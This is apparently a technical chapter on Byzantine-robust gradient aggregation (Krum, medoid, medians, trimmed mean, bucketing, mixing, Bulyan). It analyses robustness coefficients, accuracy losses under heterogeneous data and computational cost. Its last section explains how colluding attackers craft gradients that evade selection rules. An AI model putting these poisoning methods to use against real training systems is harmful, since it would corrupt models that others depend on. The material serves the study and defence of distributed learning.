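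Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later under easier conditions, with 20 workers and mini-batches of 32 on MNIST, averaging each result over ten runs. Without attackers, Krum and the medoid were still the slowest rules, but all the rules performed almost equally. Increasing the mini-batch from three examples to 32 cuts the noise in each gradient by a factor of about 3.3, which may explain much of the improvement. When six workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 in each entry, averaging failed, and Krum and the medoid again did worst among the robust rules, by a small margin. Under the attack that multiplied the reversed gradients by 10²⁰, Krum learned more slowly than it had without attackers but reached the same accuracy. With f = 6, Krum scores each vector by its distances to 12 neighbors. An honest vector's neighbors can all come from the 13 other honest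 workers, so its score stays finite even if its distances to the hostile vectors overflow.

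## How far the chosen gradient can be from the honest average

Krum's original guarantee concerns the average direction of its output, and it no longer holds once the noise is large compared with the true gradient. More recent theory measures how far the output is from the average of the honest gradients, relative to how much those gradients differ from one another. This measure also covers heterogeneous data, because it doesn't depend on why the gradients differ. It applies both to rules that select an input and to rules that compute a new vector.

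### The robustness coefficient

Let V be the variance of the honest inputs, meaning their average squared distance from the honest average. *Fixing by Mixing* calls a rule (f, κ)-robust if the squared distance from its output to the honest average is at most κV. This must hold for all inputs and for every choice of n − f of them as the honest ones, because the server has no way to identify the honest inputs. With κ = 1, the output can be as far from the honest average as a typical honest input is, and with κ = 4 it can be twice as far.

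In the earlier example, the honest workers reported 0.7, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.25, so V is 0.033. Krum chose 1.1, with a squared error of 0.01, or 0.30 times V. The medoid was 0.95, with a squared error of 0.08 times V. A rule's κ must be at least as large as the largest such ratio over all possible inputs.

If a rule satisfies the definition with κ = 5, it also does so with κ = 6, so two papers can give different values for one rule without either being wrong. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, remove this ambiguity by defining the robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest value that works:

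κ* = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / V_S,

where F is the rule, x̄_S and V_S are the average and variance of the inputs in S, and the supremum covers all inputs and all sets S of size n − f. A single example is enough to prove a lower bound on κ*, whereas an upper bound needs an argument that covers every possible input. For most rules, including Krum, the two have not yet met.

Some papers define κ without squaring the distances. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) compares the output's distance from the honest average with the honest inputs' average distance from it. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, the standard proof for the geometric median gives κ = 2.25 under this definition and 5.06 under the squared one. Values of κ from the two kinds of paper are therefore not comparable.

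### From a single step to a whole training run

Suppose each honest worker computes its gradient on all of its own data, so that there is no sampling noise. Let g be the average of these gradients and R the vector that the server uses. If the step size is 1/L, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change, one step changes the honest workers' average loss by at most

(‖R − g‖² − ‖g‖²) / (2L).

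The loss therefore falls whenever the error R − g is shorter than g itself. Robustness limits the squared error to κV, and V depends on how different the workers' data are. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that V ≤ G² + B²‖g‖². G covers disagreement that remains even where the average gradient is zero, and B covers disagreement that grows with the gradient. Substituting this limit shows that the loss falls by at least

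[(1 − κB²)‖g‖² − κG²] / (2L).

This is positive only while ‖g‖² is larger than κG²/(1 − κB²). Training is therefore sure to make progress until ‖g‖² falls to about that level, and may stall there. If κB² is 1 or more, the argument gives no guarantee of progress.

Earlier analyses, including the one in *Fixing by Mixing*, set B to zero, which excludes even simple problems. Suppose two workers fit a single parameter θ, and their gradients are θ and 0. The average gradient is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4. The variance grows without limit as θ grows, so no fixed G is large enough to bound it. But it always equals the square of the average gradient, so B = 1 and G = 0 fit this case exactly.

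Computing gradients on small random batches adds sampling noise with variance σ². *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) shows that the squared gradient may then stall at a level proportional to κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²), but that the σ² term disappears in the long run if each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum. The size of κ matters most when workers have different data, because when they all draw from the same data, G and B are zero, and with momentum any rule with a finite κ eventually brings the gradient close to zero.

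Ruan and colleagues also prove that the κG²/(1 − κB²) term is unavoidable in general. Their proof uses a rule designed to make the largest error that κ allows, in a harmful direction, at every step. Knowing only a rule's κ is therefore not enough to guarantee a better result. Krum may do better than its coefficient suggests, since its worst-case inputs need not occur at every step.

### A floor for every rule

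No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). The proof in *Fixing by Mixing* places n − f inputs at 0 and f inputs at 1. The inputs at 0 might be exactly the honest ones. Their variance would then be zero, so any rule with a finite coefficient must return 0.

But the f inputs at 1 might all be honest, with the attackers' inputs among the zeros. The honest average is then f/(n − f), and the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The squared error of the output 0 is f/(n − 2f) times this variance.

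With n = 100 and f = 10, the floor is 10/80 = 0.125. It rises to 0.5 at f = 25 and 4.5 at f = 45.

A rule that reached the floor would satisfy κB² < 1 whenever f/n < 1/(2 + B²), but Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that reaches it exactly. They prove that no training algorithm can guarantee a bounded error when f/n is beyond 1/(2 + B²). With B = 1, this limit is one third of the workers instead of one half. In their test on handwritten digits, each worker had images of only one digit, and every rule they tried failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

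### Why Krum's error is limited

The 2026 proof covers the version of Krum that scores each input by its average squared distance to the n − f nearest inputs, including itself.

The first step is to show that the selected input's score is at most 2V. An honest input's score is at most its average squared distance to the n − f honest inputs, because its n − f nearest inputs are, on average, no further from it than those are. Averaged over all the honest inputs, that squared distance is 2V, because the squared distance between two independent random draws is, on average, twice the variance. At least one honest input therefore has a score of at most 2V, and Krum selects the input with the lowest score.

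The second step connects the selected input to the honest average. The n − f inputs nearest to the selected one and the n − f honest inputs come from the same n inputs, so the two groups share at least n − 2f. With n = 100 and f = 10, at least 80 of the 90 inputs nearest to the selected one are honest.

Each shared input gives a route from the selected input to the honest average. The average squared length of the first leg, from the selected input to the shared one, is at most 2V × 90/80 = 2.25V. The factor 90/80 is needed because the score averages over 90 inputs, and the 80 shared ones could account for all of the distance. By the same reasoning, the average squared length of the second leg is at most V × 90/80 = 1.125V. Taking square roots and adding the legs gives a distance of at most (1.5 + 1.06)√V, or about 2.56√V, and squaring this gives 6.56V. In general,

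κ* ≤ (1 + √2)² (n − f)/(n − 2f).

The earlier bound in *Fixing by Mixing* has 6 in place of (1 + √2)² ≈ 5.83, which gives 6.75 for the same numbers. Both proofs use the same two steps, but the older one combines the two distances with the looser inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b².

### Nearly half the inputs at each of two points

For a lower bound, Bareilles and colleagues place 49 of 100 inputs at 1 and 51 at 0. The 90 inputs nearest to an input at 0 are the 51 zeros and 39 of the ones, so an input at 0 scores 39/90. An input at 1 scores 41/90, so Krum returns 0.

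Now suppose that the ten attackers are all among the zeros. The honest inputs are then 49 ones and 41 zeros, with an average of 0.544 and a variance of 0.248. Krum's squared error is 0.296, which is 1.20 times the variance. For any even n, the same arrangement gives

κ* ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2).

Krum's coefficient for n = 100 and f = 10 therefore lies between about 1.20 and 6.56. Even 1.20 is more than nine times the floor.

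Most of this loss remains even without attackers. With f = 0, the bound is (n − 2)/(n + 2), or 0.96 for 100 inputs. All the inputs are honest and their average is 0.49, but Krum still returns 0, and its squared error nearly equals the variance of the inputs. The average would have no error by this measure. Using more machines doesn't help, because the bound gets closer to 1 as n grows.

When n is even, no selection rule can have a coefficient below n/(n − 2f), which equals 1 when f = 0. For example, if 50 inputs are at 0 and 50 are at 1, a selection rule must return 0 or 1, and all ten attackers could be at the point it returns. That would leave 40 honest inputs there and 50 at the other point, so the squared error would be 50/40 = 1.25 times the honest variance.

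A similar loss occurs even when the gradients don't form two clusters. In high dimensions, the errors of honest gradients are typically nearly perpendicular, so each honest gradient is at a squared distance of roughly V from the honest average. The squared error is therefore about V whichever of them the rule selects.

The case f = 0 also shows how loose the upper bound can be. Krum's score then counts every input, so Krum returns the input nearest the overall average. V is the average squared distance of the inputs from that overall average, so the nearest input's squared distance is at most V. Krum's coefficient is therefore at most 1, whereas the two-step proof gives a bound of 5.83. At f = 10, the coefficient is probably also well below the bound of 6.56.

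### The medoid's bound

The medoid's total distance to the inputs can't exceed the average total for the honest inputs. The average distance between two honest inputs is at most √(2V), and the average distance from an honest input to the honest average is at most √V. Putting these limits into the triangle-inequality argument used earlier for the medoid gives

distance ≤ √V · [(1 + √2)(n − f) + f]/(n − 2f).

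For n = 100 and f = 10, the distance is at most 2.84√V, so the medoid's coefficient is at most about 8.1. The coefficient is also at least about 1.20, because the medoid returns 0 when 51 inputs are at 0 and 49 are at 1, even if 10 of the inputs at 0 are dishonest.

*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) measures the medoid's distance from the center of the smallest ball that contains all the honest inputs. That distance is at most (3n − 2f)/(n − 2f) times the ball's radius, or 3.5 radii in this example. The paper also proves that the medoid cannot be guaranteed to lie within two radii of the center. The radius depends on the most extreme honest inputs, so one unusual honest worker can weaken the guarantee considerably.

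### Averaging the inputs with the best scores

Multi-Krum gives every input a Krum score and returns the average of the m inputs with the lowest scores. It is the same as Krum when m = 1 and the plain average when m = n. Published choices of m differ. Bareilles and colleagues recommend n − f as the strongest candidate, while *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) uses n − f − 2. Any m above n − f is unsafe because, with f attackers, the average must include at least one attacker's vector.

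For the seven reports in the earlier example, the version that counts n − f inputs gives the best scores to 1.0, 0.95 and 1.1. With m = 3, Multi-Krum returns about 1.017, which no worker reported. With m = 5, it averages all five honest values and returns 1.0, which one worker happened to report.

Multi-Krum avoids the 1.25 limit because it averages several inputs instead of returning one of them. Given 49 inputs at 1 and 51 at 0, Multi-Krum with m = 90 averages all the zeros and 39 of the ones, and returns 0.433. The honest average is 0.544, so the squared error is 0.05 times the honest variance, compared with 1.20 for Krum. A selection rule could not have come as close because it would have had to return 0 or 1.

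Multi-Krum does worse on a different arrangement. Suppose that ten honest inputs are at −1, 80 honest inputs are at 0, and the ten attackers are just below 1. The attackers are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest inputs at −1, so they get better scores, and Multi-Krum's 90 selected inputs are the zeros and the attackers. The output is about +0.11, while the honest average is about −0.11. This error is twice as large as the one that gives the floor, and the honest variance is the same, so the squared error is four times as large. The resulting lower bound is 4f/(n − 2f), which is 0.5 here, and it holds whenever n > 3f.

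The upper bound for m = 90 is about 2.62. Bareilles and colleagues obtain it by separately bounding how far the honest and hostile inputs among the 90 can shift the output. The honest ones can shift it by at most √V. At most ten are hostile, and low scores keep them fairly close, so they can shift it by at most 0.62√V. Adding the two and squaring gives 2.62V.

A small m brings no proven benefit. For these values of n and f, the upper bound stays at Krum's 6.56 until m reaches 39, then falls to 4.95 at m = 50 and 2.62 at m = 90. When attackers are a very small share of the workers, the bound starts to fall at about m = 0.17n.

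### Comparing the rules

The table lists the bounds for n = 100 and f = 10. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the ten largest and ten smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.5 | 2.62 |
| Geometric median | 1.20 | 5.06 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.20 | 5.06 |
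| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Medoid | 1.20 | 8.1 |

*Fixing by Mixing* gives the upper bounds for the trimmed mean and the two medians. The medians' lower bound uses the same example as Krum's, with 49 ones and 51 zeros, because both medians also return 0 on those inputs. An even split between ones and zeros raises the lower bound to 1.25 for Krum and the medoid.

If the intervals between two rules' lower and upper bounds overlap, the bounds don't show which rule has the smaller coefficient. The medians have a smaller upper bound than Krum, but Krum's true coefficient could be 1.5 and the geometric median's 4, or the reverse. The order of Krum and Multi-Krum is also unresolved by the bounds in the table.

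A small change to the published proof is enough to show that Multi-Krum has a smaller coefficient than Krum for these values of n, f and m. The honest inputs' deviations from their own average sum to zero, so the deviations of the selected honest inputs cancel those of the omitted ones, of which there are at most ten. This limits the selected honest inputs' contribution to the error to √(10/90) = 0.33 times √V, compared with √V in the published proof. Adding the 0.62 from the hostile inputs and squaring gives an upper bound of about 0.90 on Multi-Krum's coefficient, which is below the lower bound on Krum's.

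The trimmed mean's coefficient is also smaller than those of Krum, the medoid and both medians, because its upper bound of 0.84 is below all their lower bounds. The bounds prove this advantage only when attackers are fairly few. With 100 workers, the intervals for Krum and the trimmed mean overlap from f = 14 onward.

These differences affect how much heterogeneity the training guarantee allows. The guarantee requires κB² to be less than 1, so Krum's proven upper bound on κ covers only problems with B² below 0.15, while the trimmed mean's covers B² up to about 1.19. Even if Krum's true κ were 1.25, B² would have to be below 0.8.

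A smaller coefficient does not guarantee better training under a particular attack. With 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, the trimmed mean has a smaller upper bound on its coefficient than the geometric median. But in *Fixing by Mixing*'s tests on handwritten digits with very heterogeneous data, the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy across five attacks was 27%, and the geometric median's was 58%.

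## What selection costs when every input is honest

Guarding against attackers with a robust rule has drawbacks at every step, even if nobody ever attacks. Selecting one gradient discards most of the precision that comes from having many machines. It can also favor some workers' data so consistently that the model never learns from the rest. And comparing every pair of gradients takes extra computation.

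### Using one machine out of twenty

Suppose 20 honest workers each report the true gradient plus independent noise, and let V be the average squared length of one worker's noise. Averaging the 20 reports cancels much of the noise and leaves an expected squared error of V/20. If the server instead used one report chosen at random and ignored the other 19, the expected squared error would be V.

Krum and the medoid select a central report, which could be more accurate than a random one. For single numbers it is, since the median of 20 reports with Gaussian noise has only about 1.5 times the squared error of their average. In high dimensions, a central report is barely more accurate than a random one. If a noise vector has d independent Gaussian entries with equal variance, the standard deviation of its squared length is √(2/d) times the mean, or 0.14% of the mean for a million parameters.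 The smallest squared length among 20 such vectors is usually about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. Even picking the report closest to the true gradient would therefore reduce the squared error by less than 0.3% compared with a random report, whereas averaging all 20 reduces it by 95%.

Real gradient noise often varies much more in some directions than in others, so the reports' errors differ more in size and picking the best report helps more. If the noise behaved like noise in 100 dimensions, the best of the 20 reports would have about three quarters of the typical report's squared error, which is still about 15 times the squared error of the mean of all 20.

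The coordinate-wise median keeps most of the benefit of averaging because it applies the scalar rule to each coordinate separately. Its squared error under Gaussian noise is again about 1.5 times that of the average. Taking a whole vector from one source loses much more of that benefit. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) gives an example with four clients, the participants that train a shared model without pooling their data. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both average the two middle values in each coordinate, while Krum uses one client's whole update.

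How much the extra noise slows training depends on its size relative to the true gradient g. If the server's vector is correct on average and has expected squared error v, then with the best step size the expected loss falls by at least

‖g‖⁴ / (2L(‖g‖² + v)),

where L again limits how quickly the gradient can change. Early in training, ‖g‖² might be 100V, and averaging 20 gradients instead of using one improves this guaranteed progress by only 1%. When ‖g‖² has fallen to V, averaging gives 1.9 times as much progress per step, and at V/100 it gives 17 times as much.

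Workers can offset the extra noise by each processing 20 times as many examples. Momentum reduces the noise with less computation. If each worker sends a running average that keeps 90% of its previous value and adds 10% of the new gradient, the noise variance eventually falls by a factor of 19, as long as the parameters move slowly enough for the older gradients to remain relevant. But a server that averages can use momentum too, which again makes its noise variance 20 times lower than that of a server that selects.

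### An error that more workers don't reduce

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives examples in which even an unlimited number of honest workers doesn't help. In the simplest, an odd number of workers each report +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean is 0. The average of 10,001 reports is typically about 0.01 from 0, but Krum and the median always return +1 or −1.

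In this example, the output is +1 as often as −1, so over many small steps much of the error would cancel. An uneven split causes a more lasting error. If each worker reports +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, the true mean is 0.2. With 101 workers, +1 has a majority about 98% of the time, so the output is nearly always +1, which is five times the true mean.

The problem can also occur when the reports form a single cluster. In another of their examples, each report x has density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1, with a single peak at 1 and a long right tail. The mean is 1.5. The probability of exceeding x is x⁻³, which equals one half at x = 2^(1/3), so the median is about 1.26. As the sample grows, the sample median approaches 1.26 rather than the mean.

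Krum's output here depends on f, the number of attackers it is set to tolerate. With f = 0, each score leaves out only the most distant input, and the output approaches 1.5 as n grows. If f is a fifth of n, each central input's score leaves out the most distant fifth, all of it in the right tail, and the output approaches about 1.23. The allowance for attackers is enough to create the bias, even when there are none.

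The error can carry over to the trained model. Suppose training fits a single number θ by minimizing the expected value of (θ − x)²/2, so that each worker's gradient is θ − x. Training with the average brings θ to 1.5. Training with the median stops at θ = 1.26, where the median gradient is zero and the loss is about 8% above the minimum. According to a theorem in the 2021 paper, on some simple convex problems with noise of bounded variance, training with the average converges, but training with Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median almost surely does not reach the optimum. This holds for any number of workers and with no attackers.

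The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that they are common. Karimireddy and colleagues think these rules may be enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where gradient noise is nearly Gaussian. They advise caution with small batches, which can produce separate clusters of gradients, and with imbalanced data or language tasks, where the noise often has heavy tails.

Larger batches help when all workers draw from the same data. If each worker in the 60% example averages 100 draws before reporting, the reports spread fairly evenly around 0.2, so the median is close to the true mean. When workers hold different data, a larger batch only gives a more precise estimate of the gradient on each worker's own data.

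### Digits the model never learned

Two experiments on handwritten digits, both without attackers, show the effect in neural networks. In the 2021 paper, each digit was half as common as the one before, the images were shuffled among 16 workers, and each gradient was computed from a single image. Half the gradients in a typical step came from the most common digit and a quarter from the next. Models trained with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum learned only those two digits, so their accuracy reached about 75%, which matches the two digits' combined share of the images.

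The other experiment used batches of 32 images but gave the workers different data. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) again made each digit about half as common as the one before, then sorted the images by digit and divided them into equal parts, one per worker. The main text lists 20 workers, but the appendix lists 24. With 20, about ten workers would have held only the most common digit. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. For comparison, it includes centered clipping, which shortens each input's difference from a reference point before averaging.

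| Rule | Workers draw from the same data | Workers hold different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |

Under the three rules that fell below 90%, the model learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits. The damage is greater than the accuracies suggest, because the test images were imbalanced in the same way as the training images. A model that always recognizes the three most common digits and never the other seven would score about 88% on this test, but about 30% if all digits were equally common.

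Krum was the only one of the three rules to return an existing gradient, and it did best, although its results varied most between runs. Selection is therefore not the only source of the bias. All three rules return a gradient near the middle of the inputs, which is close to one digit's gradient when half the workers hold that digit. Krum may have done better because it ran with f = 0, so each gradient's score left out only the input farthest from it.

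*SpectralKrum* (2025) objects that when honest gradients form several clusters, the geometric median can be a compromise that matches no client's direction. The geometric median is at fault because it gives large clusters more than their share of influence. Compromise is not a fault in itself, since the average is a compromise too.

Krum can exclude minorities even more completely in small groups. With four clients and f = 1, each score uses the distance to a single neighbor, so the two most similar clients always tie for the best score. A tie-break by ID number then picks the same client whenever that pair is closest. The two clients with less typical data have no influence in those rounds.

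There is much less evidence for language models. In 2026, Bolatov and colleagues trained a model with about 400,000 parameters to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text, giving each of 20 workers a different stretch of it. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely characters that would leave the same uncertainty. With their own optimizer, perplexity fell from above 60 to about 10.3 to 10.7 with Krum and 10.1 to 10.7 with the two medians. Krum therefore did nearly as well as the medians. But the server averaged each gradient with its neighbors before applying any rule, and three workers were attackers in every run, so the results can't show how far Krum falls behind plain averaging when everyone is honest. Results from a model this small are also weak evidence about large language models.

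Differences between workers may do less harm in larger networks. If a network can fit every worker's data at once, the honest gradients and the differences between them all shrink to zero at the same point. The 2020 paper measured B², the constant that relates disagreement to the size of the average gradient, and found that it fell as networks got wider. This may not help the model learn the rare digits, because a worker's gradient shrinks only if the server's steps help the model fit that worker's data.

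### Computing distances

Krum and the medoid compare every pair of inputs, so their computation grows in proportion to n²d, while that of the coordinate-wise median grows in proportion to nd. *Fixing by Mixing* gives the computation as nd log n for the trimmed mean and nd + d/ε² for an approximate geometric median, where ε is the allowed error.

Whether n²d is a burden depends on how much each worker computes per step. Computing a gradient in a fully connected network takes roughly six operations per parameter for each example, or 192 for a batch of 32. With 20 workers, Krum computes 190 distances at about three operations per parameter each, or 570 in total, so the server does about three times as much arithmetic as each worker. If each worker instead processed 10,000 words of text per step, the server would do only about 1% as much arithmetic as each worker.

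Memory may be the tighter limit. A server that averages gradients can add each one to a running total and then discard it, but a server that runs Krum has to keep them all, or read them again, to compare them. For a model with a billion parameters, 20 gradients take up 80 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

Faster methods exist for finding the medoid of a large set of N elements. For single numbers, the medoid is the median, which a standard selection algorithm finds in time proportional to N. For general distances, RAND estimates each element's average distance to the others by averaging its distances to a random sample of anchors. TOPRANK uses RAND's estimates to discard unpromising elements, then computes exact averages for the rest. Under certain assumptions its running time grows roughly as N^(5/3), and it finds the true medoid with high probability.

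Newling and Fleuret (2016), in *A Sub-Quadratic Exact Medoid Algorithm*, avoid both the sampling error and most of the distances. Their method, trimed, works as follows:

1. Put the elements in random order and give each one a lower bound of zero on its average distance to the others.
2. Take the next element. If its lower bound is no smaller than the best average found so far, skip it.
3. Otherwise, measure its distance to every other element, compute the average and record it if it is the best so far.
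4. Use these distances to raise the other elements' lower bounds. If the measured element has an average distance of 10 and another element lies 25 away from it, the triangle inequality guarantees that the other's average is at least 15.
5. Return to step 2 until no elements remain. The best one recorded is the medoid.

In a fixed number of dimensions and under mild assumptions, the method computes the distances to all other elements for only about √N of the N elements, so the total number of distances grows as N^(3/2). On a set of 100,000 points in a plane, it did this for 2,180 points, compared with 57,944 for TOPRANK.

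In high dimensions, trimed saves almost no computation. On about 6,700 digit images with 784 pixels each, it had to measure 6,514 of them. When all distances are similar, an element's average distance is close to its distance from any other element. The lower bound in step 4 is the difference between these two values, so it is near zero and rules out almost no elements. Gradients have far more dimensions than these images, and with 20 workers there are few distances to compute anyway.

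Sampling is more useful for choosing among many written answers. Comparing every pair of a thousand answers takes 499,500 comparisons, while comparing each answer with 50 others chosen at random takes about 50,000. Sampling also doesn't rely on the triangle inequality, which trimed requires and many text similarity measures violate.

### Averaging small groups first

A rule that loses no accuracy when there are no attackers must return the honest average. Karimireddy and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a robust rule, which limits the expected squared error to cδρ², where c is a constant, δ is the share of Byzantine inputs and ρ² limits the expected squared distance between two honest inputs. When δ = 0, this limit is zero. Selection rules can't meet this standard, because the honest average is rarely one of the inputs.

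Bucketing, the repair they propose, averages some of the inputs before applying the rule:

1. Shuffle the n inputs at random, with a new shuffle at every step.
2. Divide them into groups of s, with a smaller last group if necessary.
3. Average the inputs in each group.
4. Apply Krum, a median or another robust rule to the group averages.

Suppose ten honest workers report +1 and ten report −1, and the workers are shuffled into pairs. Each pair's average is +1, 0 or −1, and on average about half the pairs are mixed, giving 0. There are always as many pairs at +1 as at −1, so if any pair is mixed, Krum and the median both return 0, which is the true average. Only about one shuffle in 730 produces no mixed pair. Reshuffling at every step also combines each worker's data with different partners, so no part of the data is consistently left out.

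Bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s, but one hostile input is enough to corrupt a whole group. If the attackers all fall into different groups, their share of the inputs is s times as large as before. With 20 workers, three of them attackers, the trade is as follows:

| Group size s | Number of averages | Noise variance of an honest average | Largest corrupted share |
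|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | V | 15% |
| 2 | 10 | V/2 | 30% |
| 4 | 5 | V/4 | 60% |

With groups of four, the three attackers land in three different groups in 56% of shuffles and so control most of the averages. No rule can be reliable then. The theorem in the 2020 paper therefore sets the group size s to δ_max/δ, rounded down, where δ_max is the largest corrupted share that the next rule can handle. Its proof requires δ_max to be below 1/4 for Krum and below 1/2 for the medians. With three attackers among 20, this allows groups of three for the geometric median but no grouping for Krum. If the designer assumes there are no attackers, s can equal n, and bucketing becomes the plain average.

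In the imbalanced digit experiment, groups of two raised accuracy from 89.90% to 93.27% for Krum, from 80.36% to 95.59% for the coordinate-wise median and from 82.60% to 97.34% for the geometric median. Averaging scored 98.74%. Krum still trailed averaging by more than five points, and a model that learned four of the ten digits would score about the same as Krum.

Bucketing also reduces computation. Krum computes 45 distances between ten averages, instead of 190 between 20 gradients. An earlier version of the method copied each gradient s times and formed n groups, which gave almost the same convergence but did not reduce computation.

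With bucketing, Krum returns an average of s gradients. No worker reported that average, so an engineer can trace it only to a group. Bucketing is also unsuitable for labels, which can't be averaged.

### Mixing each input with its neighbors

*Fixing by Mixing* criticizes bucketing for depending on luck. Its guarantee is an average over shuffles, and an unlucky shuffle may leave the honest averages as far apart as the original inputs, or spread the attackers over as many groups as possible. The alternative it proposes, nearest-neighbor mixing, has no random step:

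1. Compute the distance between every pair of inputs.
2. For each input, find the n − f nearest inputs, counting the input itself.
3. Replace the input with the average of those n − f inputs.
4. Apply a robust rule to the n new vectors.

In the earlier example of ten reports of +1 and ten of −1, suppose the designer allows for f = 4 attackers although there are none. The 16 inputs nearest to each +1 are ten at +1 and six at −1, so mixing replaces it with their average, 0.25. Each −1 likewise becomes −0.25. Any rule that selects one of the mixed values then has an error of 0.25 instead of 1. If f = 0, every input becomes the overall average, and the choice of rule no longer matters.

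Mixing doesn't multiply the attackers' share, because there are still n vectors and at most f of them come from attackers. But hostile inputs that lie close to honest ones can enter the honest workers' mixtures. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that if a rule has robustness coefficient κ, then mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

(8f/(n − f))·(κ + 1).

With 100 workers and f = 1, this lowers the proven upper bound for Krum from about 5.9 to 0.56. With f = 10, the bound is 6.7, slightly worse than the 6.56 for Krum alone. The proven bound therefore improves greatly only when there are few attackers.

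Even so, mixing did well in the paper's digit tests with four attackers among 17 workers. Krum's lowest accuracy across the five attacks was 10%. Bucketing raised it to 36% and mixing to 70%. For the geometric median, bucketing reduced the lowest accuracy from 58% to 40%, while mixing raised it to 75%. Bucketing may have done harm because dividing 17 inputs into pairs leaves nine averages, and four attackers can corrupt four of them, which is a larger share.

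Mixing takes about as much computation as Krum, because it also needs every pairwise distance. Krum must then compute the distances between the mixed vectors as well. Mixing adds proportionally more computation to the coordinate-wise median, whose own computation grows only in proportion to n.

After mixing, Krum returns the average of one input's n − f nearest inputs, which makes it very similar to Multi-Krum. In the example with f = 4, that average combines 16 of the 20 reports. Most of the noise cancels, but the output is a value that no worker sent. An engineer who finds a bad step therefore has 16 workers to investigate.

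## Attacks that selection rules miss, and the defences

Krum and the medoid ignore inputs that lie far from the rest, so a capable attacker submits one that lies close. In high dimensions, such an input can still contain a large error. Suppose each of the d entries in an honest gradient has independent noise with standard deviation s. The gradient's total error then has a length of about s√d, and two honest gradients are about s√(2d) apart. A hostile vector equal to the true gradient plus an error of length E is about √(ds² + E²) from each honest one. If E is less than s√d, the hostile vector is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another, and both rules will select it.

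With a million parameters, the attacker can use an error whose length is up to 1,000 times the noise in a single entry. The attacker can put the whole error into one entry or spread it across all of them.

### One entry badly wrong

In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) consider an attacker who puts the whole error into one entry. In a vector of a million entries, 999,999 look perfect and one is wrong by almost 1,000*s*. The possible error in that entry grows with √d, so larger models are more exposed.

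Colluding attackers can move a little further from the honest mean by all sending the same vector. Krum selects the input with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbors, and with 25 workers, five of them attackers, it counts 18 neighbors. Suppose honest vectors have d coordinates, each with standard deviation s, and the hostile vector is a distance E from their mean. Its neighbors are four copies at distance zero and 14 honest vectors, so it scores 14(ds² + E²), while an honest vector scores about 18 × 2ds². Krum therefore selects the hostile vector as long as E is below about 1.25s√d.

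This is consistent with the bounds on Krum's error, which limit only its total length and allow all of it to fall on one parameter. Noise in honest inputs changes direction from round to round and mostly cancels, but an attacker can push the same parameter the same way every round. A neural network's loss has many low points, and one grossly wrong parameter can lead training to a poor one. The gradient shrinks near a poor low point just as it does near a good one, so a proof of convergence doesn't guarantee a useful model.

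The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean resist this attack because they keep each entry within the honest range. Bulyan, the defense that El Mhamdi and colleagues propose, combines trimming with selection:

1. Run Krum on the inputs and move the one it selects into a separate set.
2. Run Krum on the remaining inputs, and repeat until the set holds n − 2f inputs.
3. In each coordinate, find the median of the set's values and average the n − 4f values nearest to it.

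At least n − 3f of the values in the set are honest, and step 3 averages only n − 4f. A hostile value can therefore enter the average only if some honest value is at least as far from the median. This limits the error in each coordinate to roughly the spread of the honest values in that coordinate, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3. At that minimum, the selected set holds 2f + 3 inputs, so honest inputs outnumber hostile ones, and step 3 averages three values per coordinate. Krum's last run has only 2f + 1 inputs to choose from, fewer than its guarantee requires, so hostile inputs may enter the set and step 3 has to limit their effect.

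Bulyan needs 23 workers to tolerate five attackers, while Krum needs 13. Bulyan's output also cannot be traced to a single worker, as a selected input can, because different entries can come from different workers.

### Shifts that hide in the noise

Trimming each coordinate doesn't stop an attacker who spreads the error evenly. Shifting each of a million entries by s produces an error with the same Euclidean length as shifting one entry by 1,000 × s, but every entry looks normal.

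*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which the attackers first do the training step honestly on their own data. They use their results to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each entry across all workers, so they don't need to see any honest worker's report. They then all report the mean plus z standard deviations for each entry.

To control a median, the attackers need some honest workers to report values more extreme than theirs. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, two honest workers would give them a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues calculate that the attackers can shift their values by up to z = 1.75 standard deviations, since about 4% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. But the two workers must come from the 26 honest ones, and 4% of 26 is only about one worker. For the expected number to be two, z can be at most about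 1.43.

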